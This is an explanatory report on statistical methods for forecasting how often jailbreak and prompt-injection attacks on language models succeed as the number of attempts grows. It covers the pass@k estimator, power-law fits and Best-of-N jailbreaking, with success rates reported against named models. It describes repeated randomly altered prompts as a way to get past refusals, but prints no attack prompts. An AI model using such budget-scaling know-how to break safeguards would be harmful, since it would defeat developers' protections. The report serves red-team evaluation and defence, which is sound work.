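# Forecasting attack success from the number of attempts: how success curves are extrapolated to larger budgets, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

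## Attack success, attempt budgets and the forecasting problem

Forecasting attack success means using data from a few attempts to estimate how often an attacker would get a language model to do something harmful over many attempts. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but this training does not guarantee refusal. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. An attacker can also vary the prompt. An attack that gets past a refusal is called a jailbreak. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

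Evaluators usually test for this with a fixed set of harmful requests. In each attempt at a request, the attacker sends one prompt, the model returns one response, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person or a program, and it makes mistakes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker, model and judge as a pipeline. Any success rate is specific to that combination, and changing one part can change the rate.

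The attempt budget, N, is the number of attempts the attacker may make on each request. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the average share of requests that succeed at least once within N attempts. If 12 out of 50 requests succeed at least once in ten attempts, the measured ASR@10 is 24%, whether each of the 12 succeeded once or ten times. The remaining 76% is the failure rate at 10.

The budget can matter as much as the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open model, in their original wording and with no jailbreak at all. With one response per request, their strictest judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness, the same judge counted a success on half of the requests. (An informal reading by hand put the figure nearer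 42%.)

Some figures reported as an "attack success rate" are not ASR@N. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that the attempt budget and the stopping rule determine whether a rate describes single attempts, cumulative success or the time to a first success, so a report that omits them may be measuring something other than what readers assume. Anthropic's results for a browser agent are an example. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but the reported rate, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, is the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded could be far higher.

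### One request, many attempts

Take a single request, and let p be its per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt at it succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

chance of at least one success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues work through an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01. The chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, though the model and the attack stay the same. When the number of attempts N is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is close to N times p. It reaches about 63% at N = 1/p, then levels off towards 100%.

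Both conditions matter. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt in response is not making independent attempts, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such history-dependent methods from its analysis. The formula fits best when the attacker repeatedly draws fresh variations from the same source.

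### Why the average p gives the wrong answer

Requests differ. Writing p_i for the per-attempt success probability of request i,

ASR@N = the average, over all requests i, of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N.

Averaging the p_i first and applying the formula once gives the right answer at N = 1, but too high an answer at every larger N unless all the requests are equally hard. Suppose half the requests in a set have p = 0.019 and the other half p = 0.001. The average is 0.01, which gives the figures above, 60% at 90 attempts and 98% at 400. The true ASR@N is 45% at 90 and 66% at 400. By 400 attempts, attacks have succeeded on nearly all of the easier requests, so further attempts on them add almost nothing, but they have still failed on two thirds of the harder ones. The overestimate occurs because 1 − (1 − p)^N is a concave function of p. Its slope falls as p rises, so a request with p above the average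 raises ASR@N by less than a request equally far below the average lowers it.

Published results show the same gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Using 4.7% for every case, the formula gives 38% at ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% at 100, far above it. Differences in difficulty would produce this pattern, though dependence between attempts could also contribute.

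### Estimating ASR@N from data

An evaluator never sees p. What the evaluator has is a count: c successes in n attempts at a request. For budgets up to n, there is a standard way to turn such counts into an estimate of ASR@N, and it comes from work on computer programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wanted to know how often a model would solve a programming problem if it could submit k programs, a quantity they call pass@k. It is the same quantity as ASR@N, with a solved problem in place of a successful attack. For each problem they estimate it as

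1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and N stands in for their k. They then average over problems.

In the fraction, C(n, N) counts the possible sets of N attempts from the n on record, and C(n − c, N) counts the sets that contain only failures. With ten attempts and one success, there are 252 possible sets of five, and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate at N = 5 is 50%. The table applies this estimator to a test set of three requests and compares it with the naive plug-in estimator discussed below.

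| Successes in 10 attempts | Combinatorial estimate, N = 5 | Naive plug-in, N = 5 | Combinatorial estimate, N = 1,000 | Naive plug-in, N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | undefined | 100% |
| 3 | 92% | 83% | undefined | 100% |
| Average over the three | 47% | 41% | undefined | 67% |

Chen and colleagues prove that the combinatorial estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N. This holds because the attempts in any set of N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the estimator averages over all such sets. It also uses all n attempts, which makes it less noisy than scoring only the first N. In their tests, they took 200 samples per problem to estimate success at budgets of up to 100.

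The formula stops at N = n because a set of 1,000 attempts can't be drawn from ten. No unbiased estimator exists for larger N. The expected value of any statistic based on n independent attempts at one request is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas (1 − p)^N has degree N, so the two cannot agree for every p when N exceeds n. Estimating success at a larger budget therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, for example that the success curve follows a power law, or that p varies across requests according to some known family of distributions.

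### Why evaluators extrapolate

Evaluators rely on such assumptions because measuring success directly at large budgets is expensive. Feng and colleagues use a set of 159 HarmBench requests, so measuring ASR@1,000 for one attack, one model and one judge takes up to 159,000 attempts. Each attempt involves generating a prompt, paying for a response and judging it. Measuring only 100 attempts per request lowers the maximum to 15,900.

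The calculation is different for attackers, who can automate the work, run it in parallel and stop at the first success, and who may care about only one request. Feng and colleagues consider thousands of attempts realistic. Developers' published figures mostly cover far fewer. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gives a single score.

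The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters of a prompt had a lower success rate than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the two threats by ASR@1 would have prioritized defending against the attack that was less successful over fifteen attempts.

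### The naive plug-in and its blind spot

The most obvious way past N = n is to estimate p by the observed frequency c/n and put that into the formula for one request:

1 − (1 − c/n)^N, averaged over requests.

This is the naive plug-in estimator. Unlike the combinatorial one, it gives a number for any N. Chen and colleagues found that it consistently underestimates success even inside the measured range, and that the gap had not fully closed when n was more than five times the budget of interest. They explain that the estimator in effect draws attempts from the record with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice as if it were two independent failures.

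The plug-in estimate is worse at budgets far above n, and the error is of a different kind. If a request has had no successes so far, c/n = 0 and the formula gives zero at every budget, which amounts to assuming that the request can never succeed. With even one success, the estimate for a request soon approaches 100%. As N grows, the overall estimate therefore rises towards the measured ASR@n, the share of requests that have already succeeded at least once, and can never exceed it. In the table it levels off at 67%, because two of the three requests had succeeded within ten attempts.

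In the earlier example, where half the requests have p = 0.019 and half have p = 0.001, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each request will see no success on about nine in ten of the harder requests and about one in seven of the easier ones. At 1,000 attempts, the true ASR is 82%, but the plug-in estimate is 47% on average.

Feng and colleagues measured the error on real attacks, using every combination of three attackers, two models and two judges. The plug-in's forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 12 percentage points on average. They were too low in eleven of the twelve combinations; in the twelfth, every request had already succeeded, so the forecast could not be too low. The largest error was about 23 points, with a forecast of 65% against an actual rate of 88%. Underestimates are the worse error for a safety decision because they make the model look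 more robust than it is.

The mistake is easy to make informally as well. After 6,000 prompt-injection attempts had all failed in one case, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that this guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. These failures do not guarantee much against the same approach either. If p were 1 in 5,000, 6,000 independent attempts would still all fail about 30% of the time, and an attacker who made 20,000 more would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

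### Three different forecasts

A forecast of attack success at a larger scale can estimate at least three quantities, and their values can differ widely. The first, ASR@N, measures success on an average request, with N attempts at each request. The second is the chance of success on one particular request, perhaps the one whose success would do the most damage. The third is the chance that a deployed model fails at least once across a large number of different queries, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the aggregate risk. The paper uses each query's elicitation probability, p_i, which is the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If each query is sent once, the aggregate risk is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i).

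For the same half-and-half set as before, with N = 400:

| Forecast | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average request, 400 attempts at each | average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^400 | 66% |
| One of the harder requests, 400 attempts | 1 − 0.999^400 | 33% |
| One of the easier requests, 400 attempts | 1 − 0.981^400 | over 99.9% |
| At least one failure in 400 different queries, half of each kind, each sent once | 1 − product of all (1 − p_i) | 98% |

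The last figure matches what the formula for one request gives at the average p of 0.01. This is expected because Feng and colleagues show that the average is correct when each attempt uses a new, randomly drawn request. The average fails for ASR@N because the attacker keeps trying the same request, and a request that is hard on the first attempt remains hard on later ones.

The third forecast also involves much larger numbers. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the average elicitation probability is one in ten million, an evaluator who samples one response to each of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a failure. A billion queries would produce about 100 failures.

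ASR@N and the aggregate risk also depend on opposite ends of the difficulty distribution, which is how p varies across requests. At large N, only requests with p near zero can still change ASR@N, because attacks have already succeeded on the rest. The aggregate risk often comes mainly from the few queries with the highest p. An evaluation that measures one end of the distribution well can therefore barely measure the other.

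## Fitting a power law to the success curve

The most common way to forecast ASR@N beyond the measured range is to plot the measured success curve on a scale that makes it look straight, fit a line, and extend the line to larger budgets. This method, which Kazdan and colleagues say was also the first, does not take individual requests into account.

### From mathematics and code to attacks

The formula behind the line comes from work on what models can do rather than on what attackers can make them do. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 tries at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming problems, and measured the share of problems solved at least once. Success kept rising over the whole range. Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of one set of programming problems with a single try and 7.1% with 10,000. To describe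 such curves they borrowed a formula that OpenAI had used to relate GPT-4's success on coding problems to training compute. In this report's notation it is

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b), or equivalently ASR@N = exp(−aN^(−b)),

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive. The level a fixes the starting point, since ASR@1 is e^(−a). The exponent b sets how fast −log(ASR@N) shrinks towards zero, and so how fast success climbs towards 100%.

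Brown and colleagues chose a and b by least squares on the success rates themselves, at up to 40 budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Most of the curves fitted well, but some did not, most notably that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs. The fits used the whole curve up to 10,000 attempts, so a close match shows that the formula describes the data but is little evidence that it could have predicted them. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family, given the same task, had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted left or right along the logarithmic budget axis. Such a shift changes a but not b.

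*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to attacks and tested its forecasts. The attack sends randomly altered versions of the same harmful request until one succeeds or the budget runs out. It was run on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and speech. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, text attacks succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. The NeurIPS version (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) kept the power-law claim and reported that the attack also succeeded against reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1.

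### The procedure step by step

Taking logarithms of the formula a second time gives

log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b log N,

which is a straight line in log N with slope −b. Hughes and colleagues fit it as follows.

1. They run the attack once on every request and record which attempts fail and which succeeds. The run on a request stops at the first success.
2. They draw each request's recorded attempts in a new random order, without replacement, until the success turns up. One pass over all the requests gives one simulated success curve, which they call a trajectory. They generate 100.
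3. They average the ASR over the 100 trajectories at each budget and take −log of the average.
4. They fit the line by linear regression. The budgets are evenly spaced in log N, because otherwise the many points at large N would dominate, and they drop the first five points.
5. To forecast, they fit a separate line to each trajectory, extend it to the target budget and average the 100 predictions. The standard deviation of the predictions supplies the error bars.

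All 100 trajectories reorder the same successes on the same requests, so they all end at the same value. These error bars therefore don't show how a second run or another set of requests would have turned out, or whether the line is the right shape.

### How well the forecasts did

Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and compared its forecast with the final measured success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for speech at 7,200 attempts. The overall average error was 4.6 points.

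That is a good result for a two-parameter line. For the six text models with fully published success rates, ASR rose by about 15 percentage points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so a forecast of no further growth would have been off by that much. However, the test extends the curve only tenfold, starting from 1,000 attempts per request, which is more than most evaluations make.

The published rates also allow a check by hand. An ordinary least-squares line through the values at 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 attempts gives these projections:

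| Model | Fitted b | ASR@1,000 | Projected ASR@10,000 | Reported ASR@10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 84.8% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 74.4% | 87.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 41.6% | 64.6% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 62.7% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.25 | 29.6% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

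The average error is under one point, whereas the real forecasts were off by 5.0 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is not quite fair, because the published averages at small budgets appear to come from reordering the full 10,000-attempt runs and so contain some information about later successes. Still, it suggests that the shape of the line was adequate over this range, and that much of the forecasting error came from estimating the curve from a short run.

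The exponent b ranges from 0.25 to 0.44 in the table, although Hughes and colleagues describe it as consistent for many models. That range is too wide for an evaluator to borrow b from another model. Projecting Gemini 1.5 Pro from its 29.6% at 1,000 attempts with GPT-4o-mini's exponent gives 64% at 10,000, which is 14 points too high. Feng and colleagues stress that the slope varies substantially with the attacker, the model and the judge, and that nobody knows it in advance.

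### Why the forecasts ran low

Forecasts were accurate for some of the more robust models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low where the final success rate was high. Hughes and colleagues attribute the low forecasts to requests that had resisted all 1,000 attempts. Resampling has no success to draw for such a request, so it counts the request as a failure at every budget, as the naive plug-in estimator does. The fitted line can still rise past the measured ASR, but its slope comes from a curve that omits any successes these requests would yield with more attempts.

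Reordering probably flattens the line in another way. If an attack first succeeds on attempt 300, the record holds 299 failures and one success, and a random reordering is equally likely to put the success in any of the 300 places. This makes early successes too common. For a request with p = 1%, the reordered records give on average a 4.7% chance of success on the first attempt and 85% within 100 attempts, while the true values are 1% and 63%. The excess disappears by the end of the run, because every reordering contains the same number of successes as the original record. The reordered curve therefore starts too high and climbs too slowly, and a line fitted to it forecasts too little success.

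To reduce the forecast error, Hughes and colleagues gave each unbroken request a small success probability. They drew it at random on a logarithmic scale between the lowest probability estimated for any broken request and a value about 32 times lower. They had tuned the width of that range on a separate run against GPT-4o-mini. The forecast error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on image attacks, the new forecasts were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

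For example, suppose the lowest estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. The repair gives the unbroken requests success probabilities spread between 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 32,000. Roughly three quarters of them would then be broken within 10,000 attempts, however robust the model is. That may be about right for a model that has already been broken on most requests, but it is far too pessimistic for one that has resisted most of them. We can't tell which case applies from the data up to 1,000 attempts, because the requests we need to forecast have no successes in that range.

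### Sensitivity to the exponent

Small differences in b produce large differences in the forecast over a long extrapolation. If an attack has ASR@100 = 1%, then −log(ASR@100) is 4.61. Multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies this number by 100^(−b), which is 0.40 if b = 0.2 and 0.25 if b = 0.3. The results are 1.83 and 1.16, so the forecast success rates at 10,000 attempts are exp(−1.83) = 16% and exp(−1.16) = 31%. Repeating the step gives the success rates at a million attempts.

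| Exponent b | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@1,000,000 | Attempts needed for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1% | 16% | 48% | about 1.3 million |
| 0.3 | 1% | 31% | 75% | about 55,000 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of two at 10,000 attempts. They differ by a factor of more than 20 in the budget an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests, which may matter more to a developer who wants to know whether an attack is affordable. Both exponents are close to values in the table of fits above, so a gap of 0.1 between models is realistic.

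The row for b = 0.3 also rises faster than independent attempts allow. When attempts are independent, doubling the budget can at most double ASR@N, because each further attempt at a request is less likely than the one before to bring its first success. In this row, ASR goes from 1% at 100 attempts to 2.4% at 200. The formula stays within the limit only where ASR is above e^(−1/b), which is 3.6% for b = 0.3 and 0.7% for b = 0.2. It therefore cannot be exact at the very low success rates that a well-defended model will produce, and an evaluator should be suspicious of an exponent fitted to them.

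### Statistical objections to the regression

Kazdan and colleagues argue that success curves violate the assumptions that justify regression. Ordinary least squares works best when each point adds new information and all points are equally noisy, but neither condition holds for the points on a success curve.

The first fault is that the points on the curve are not independent, because an evaluator computes them all from the same attempts. If a request succeeds once in ten attempts, the combinatorial estimate is 10% at a budget of one, 50% at five and 100% at ten, and all three figures come from a single count. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for any one request, the estimate at one budget determines the estimate at any other. Averaging over requests weakens this dependence but does not remove it. A curve with hundreds of points from 159 requests is still computed from only 159 counts,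 so its smoothness is not evidence of precision.

The points also differ in noise. Kazdan and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate for one request at both ends of the range. With n attempts, it is p(1 − p)/n at a budget of one and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at a budget of n. For p = 1% and n = 100, the standard deviations are 1 and 48 percentage points. Averaging over 159 such requests reduces them to about 0.08 and 3.8 points. The fit takes logarithms twice, which narrows the gap, but the last point is still nearly eight times as noisy as the first, and ordinary regression gives both the same weight.

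Extrapolation makes this worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which deals with forecasts of training loss from small models, explains that errors at the points furthest from the centre of the fitted range affect a fitted line's predictions most. For the five budgets behind the table of fits above, the forecast of log(−log ASR) at 10,000 attempts is a weighted sum of the five measured values, with weights of −0.79, −0.34, 0.26, 0.71 and 1.16 from the smallest budget to the largest. The value at 1,000 attempts is the noisiest and has the largest weight. An error in it is multiplied by 1.16 in this forecast and by 2.3 in a forecast for a million attempts.

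Dependence and unequal noise make the forecast less precise than the data allow and make a regression program's standard errors unreliable. To a first approximation, they do not bias the forecast.

A different objection concerns the curve itself. It may not follow a power law at all, as with the formal proofs in Brown and colleagues' data, or it may follow one only at large N. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the second case with a failure rate made of two terms:

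1 − ASR@N = A/N^α + B/N^β, with A much larger than B, and α larger than β.

The first term starts out larger but shrinks faster, so the second term is larger at large budgets. If A = 0.9, α = 0.5, B = 0.09 and β = 0.1 for budgets of ten attempts or more, the two terms are equal at about 316 attempts. An evaluator who stops at 100 attempts therefore measures mostly the first term.

| Attempts | True failure rate | Line through the values at 10 and 100 |
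| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The line is straight when the logarithm of the failure rate is plotted against the logarithm of the budget. At a million attempts, the forecast share of requests for which every attempt has failed is less than a fifth of the true share. The evaluator would have seen no sign of this error in the measured range, since two points always lie on a line and a few more between them would have deviated only slightly from it.

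A sum of two power laws always flattens on logarithmic axes, so a line fitted to the early part predicts too little resistance and too much attack success. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts mostly underestimated attack success. The two-term example therefore does not explain their errors, although it is a real danger for long extrapolations.

### Forecasts above 100%

Kazdan and colleagues also tested several forecasting methods on data from the two earlier studies and found the regression particularly poor, though this finding needs careful interpretation. The regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which they lowered to 100% before scoring.

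The formula that Hughes and colleagues use, ASR@N = exp(−aN^(−b)), never gives a success rate above 100%, because a is the exponential of the fitted intercept and so is always positive. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit log ASR itself as a straight line in log N, which makes ASR@N proportional to a power of N. Since success rises with the budget, their fitted line must eventually pass 100%. They cite both Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues for the method, but both of those papers describe the first formula.

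The difference is large in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text results were 41.2% at 100 attempts and 62.7% at 1,000. Each formula can pass exactly through those two points:

| Attempts | log ASR linear in log N | log(−log ASR) linear in log N | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 145% | 88% | not measured |

The forecasts above 100% therefore count against only one version of the regression. The same is true of the poor scores that Kazdan and colleagues report, if they ran the regression as they write it. Their points about dependence, unequal noise and fading terms apply to both versions.

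Kazdan and colleagues also forecast from much less data than Hughes and colleagues, using between one and about 100 attempts per problem rather than 1,000. They acknowledge that power-law fitting might be more viable with more samples. Their results are therefore compatible with the earlier paper's 4.4-point error.

Feng and colleagues make a fairer comparison by fitting the formula that Hughes and colleagues used. They show that it nearly coincides with a power law in the failure rate when success is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR are then almost equal. At a success rate of 99%, −log(ASR) is 0.01005 and 1 − ASR is 0.01. The values are 0.69 and 0.50 at 50%, and 4.61 and 0.99 at 1%, so exponents fitted on the two scales need not match. They tested forecasts from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. In both tests, the line fit had a larger average error than a method that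 uses a beta-binomial model to estimate how p varies across requests and starts its projection from the last measured rate.

Many success curves agree up to n attempts and diverge afterwards, so choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, however good the regression technique. Fitting a straight line selects just one of these curves. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) used four sets of Brown and colleagues' results to measure how far the curves can diverge. They supposed that an evaluator had made 16 attempts per problem on an unlimited supply of problems, which eliminated ordinary sampling noise. Even so, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that was compatible with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. Adding problems could not narrow this range, but increasing the attempts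 per problem to 64 narrowed it to about 3% on the two sets of competition mathematics and to almost nothing on a set of school arithmetic.

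## Why average success can follow a power law when single requests do not

For a single request, the failure rate (1 − p)^N decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every further attempt. A power law decays much more slowly, because the number of attempts has to double each time for the failure rate to shrink by the same factor again. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the average failure rate over many requests can follow a power law even when the rate for each request decays exponentially. The slow decay comes from the left tail of the difficulty distribution, where the requests with p close to zero lie.

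### Evenly spread difficulty

Suppose that p is uniform on [0, 1], so that a test set has as many requests with p between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.9 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

At large N this is a power law with exponent 1. The table compares it with a single request with p = 0.5, the average p in the uniform set.

| Attempts | Failure rate, one request with p = 0.5 | Average failure rate, p uniform on [0, 1] |
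| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | 0.10% |

The two columns diverge because the requests still unbroken are increasingly the hard ones. By 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded on practically every request with p above 0.1. The requests still unbroken have an average p of 1/102, so attempt 101 succeeds on about one in 102 of them. After 1,000 attempts, the figure is one in 1,002. Each request keeps its fixed p and its own exponential curve, but attacks break the easy ones first, so growth in the average success rate slows.

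If the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, then after N failed attempts, the next attempt succeeds on about b/N of the remaining requests.

### The general result

The uniform distribution is one case of a theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues. If the density of p is close to C p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants, then at large N the failure rate is close to C Γ(b) N^(−b). Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) does not depend on N. The same approximation holds for −log(ASR@N), which is almost equal to the failure rate when success is near 100%.

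The condition means that the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b. Lowering x tenfold leaves a tenth as many requests below it if b = 1, but about half as many if b = 0.3. A small exponent therefore means that a large part of the set is very hard and that average success climbs slowly as attempts increase.

The proof rests on the fact that only requests with p of about 1/N or less can still matter after N attempts. Attacks have almost certainly succeeded on requests with p many times larger than 1/N, so these add next to nothing to the failure rate. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and the density is close to C p^(b−1). This gives

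1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫₀^∞ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b).

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, reach the last step by substituting z = Np. This moves a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral, and the remaining integral is Γ(b), which does not depend on N.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If −log(ASR@N) follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density must be proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. This requires that the density be continuous near zero, without wild oscillations, and that no block of requests have p exactly zero. If 5% of requests could never succeed, the failure rate would level off at 5%.

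Both directions of the theorem concern the limit of large N, so a success curve that looks straight from one attempt to 10,000 does not show how many requests have p near one in a million.

### Which distributions give a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues work through several standard distributions. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods, adds the general case in the last row.

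| Distribution of p | Failure rate at large N | Power law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same p for every request | (1 − p)^N | No |
| Uniform from 0 to c | proportional to 1/N | Yes, b = 1 |
| Uniform from a to c, with a above 0 | proportional to (1 − a)^N / N | No |
| Any continuous density with a positive, finite value at zero | proportional to 1/N | Yes, b = 1 |
| Beta with parameters α and β | proportional to N^(−α) | Yes, b = α |
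| Kumaraswamy, a close relative of the beta | proportional to N^(−α) | Yes, b = α |
| Reciprocal: density proportional to 1/p from a to c, with a above 0 | proportional to (1 − a)^N / N | No |
| Density that vanishes extremely fast near zero, such as e^(−1/p) | falls faster than any power of N | No |

A spread of difficulty is therefore not enough to produce a power law. The reciprocal distribution can cover many orders of magnitude, but its lowest success probability is a, so almost every request has been broken once N is several times 1/a. Hughes and colleagues' repair for unbroken requests drew success probabilities from this distribution, and that minimum helps to explain why the repaired forecasts for image attacks were so high.

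For the beta distribution the average has an exact formula at every budget, large or small. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived it independently:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)].

Levi writes p for the chance of failure, so α and β are swapped in that paper. Setting α = β = 1 gives 1/(N + 1) again. Levi fitted the formula, with an extra factor for the highest success rate a model can reach, to several of Brown and colleagues' curves for mathematics and code. The exponent was typically about 0.35.

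Levi's paper also offers an alternative explanation, in which all requests are equally hard but attempts at the same request are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the one before. In the simplest version, the second attempt counts as half an independent attempt, the third as a third, and so on. N attempts then count as about log N independent ones, so the failure rate falls exponentially in log N, which makes it a power law in N. Levi found that this kind of model also matched the measured curves well at large budgets. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the average curve which mechanism produced it. We can distinguish them by looking at single requests, whose failure rates would follow a power law under Levi's alternative and an exponential under Schaeffer and colleagues' account.

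### The check against data

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single requests in two existing sets of results. Brown and colleagues had tested the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on 128 mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues had tested attacks on 159 harmful requests. In both sets, the curve for each problem or request fell exponentially, while the average for most models followed a power law.

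The exponential curves are weaker evidence than they look because Schaeffer and colleagues computed each one with the combinatorial estimator. When the number of attempts N is well below the number of samples n, that estimator produces a nearly exponential curve from almost any success count. For the mathematics problems, the experiment's design is better evidence. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent samples per problem, which rules out Levi's correlated attempts.

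The distribution of p is the more informative test. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for every problem and request. A Kumaraswamy distribution fitted the tails well once they added a parameter for the largest possible p, which they needed because the largest values were often only around 0.01 or 0.1. For the mathematics problems, the exponent implied by the fitted distribution agreed closely with the exponent from a line through the success curve.

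Agreement was looser for the attacks, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to how Hughes and colleagues collected the data. Each run stopped at the first success, so the record for a request contains little more than when that success occurred. The success curve is a running count of those same first successes. A power-law tail in the estimated p and a power law in the curve are therefore nearly the same observation, so the attack data provide less independent support for the theory than the mathematics data do.

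Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, was the one exception to this pattern. When Hughes and colleagues attacked it, −log(ASR@N) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the budget and that the estimated values of p have no heavy left tail, and the theory predicts no power law without that tail.

Breaking every request does not rule out a power law. If p had been uniform on [0, 1], the chance of breaking all 159 requests within 10,000 attempts would have been about 98%, and the average would still have followed a power law with b = 1. Whether the average follows a power law depends on how quickly requests become rarer as p approaches 0.

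The theorem treats requests as draws from an unlimited population, but a real test set has a hardest request. If that request's p is above zero, the average failure rate over the set must eventually fall exponentially, at the rate for that request, whichever model is attacked. Attacks on Llama 3 8B, the exception, reached that stage within 10,000 attempts, and attacks on the other models did not.

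### What the fitted exponent measures

Decugis and colleagues caution that a fitted b is an effective slope over the measured range and equals the tail exponent only in the limit. The difference can be large. If p is uniform from 0 to 0.01, a realistic maximum given what Schaeffer and colleagues found, the true exponent is 1.

| Attempts | ASR@N | Slope of the line from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
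| 10 | 4.9% | |
| 100 | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.02 |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts would fit b = 0.48 and forecast 72% success at 1,000 attempts, which is 18 percentage points too low. The difficulty distribution is the same in every row. At small budgets, even the easiest requests are mostly unbroken, so the curve does not yet depend only on the distribution's tail.

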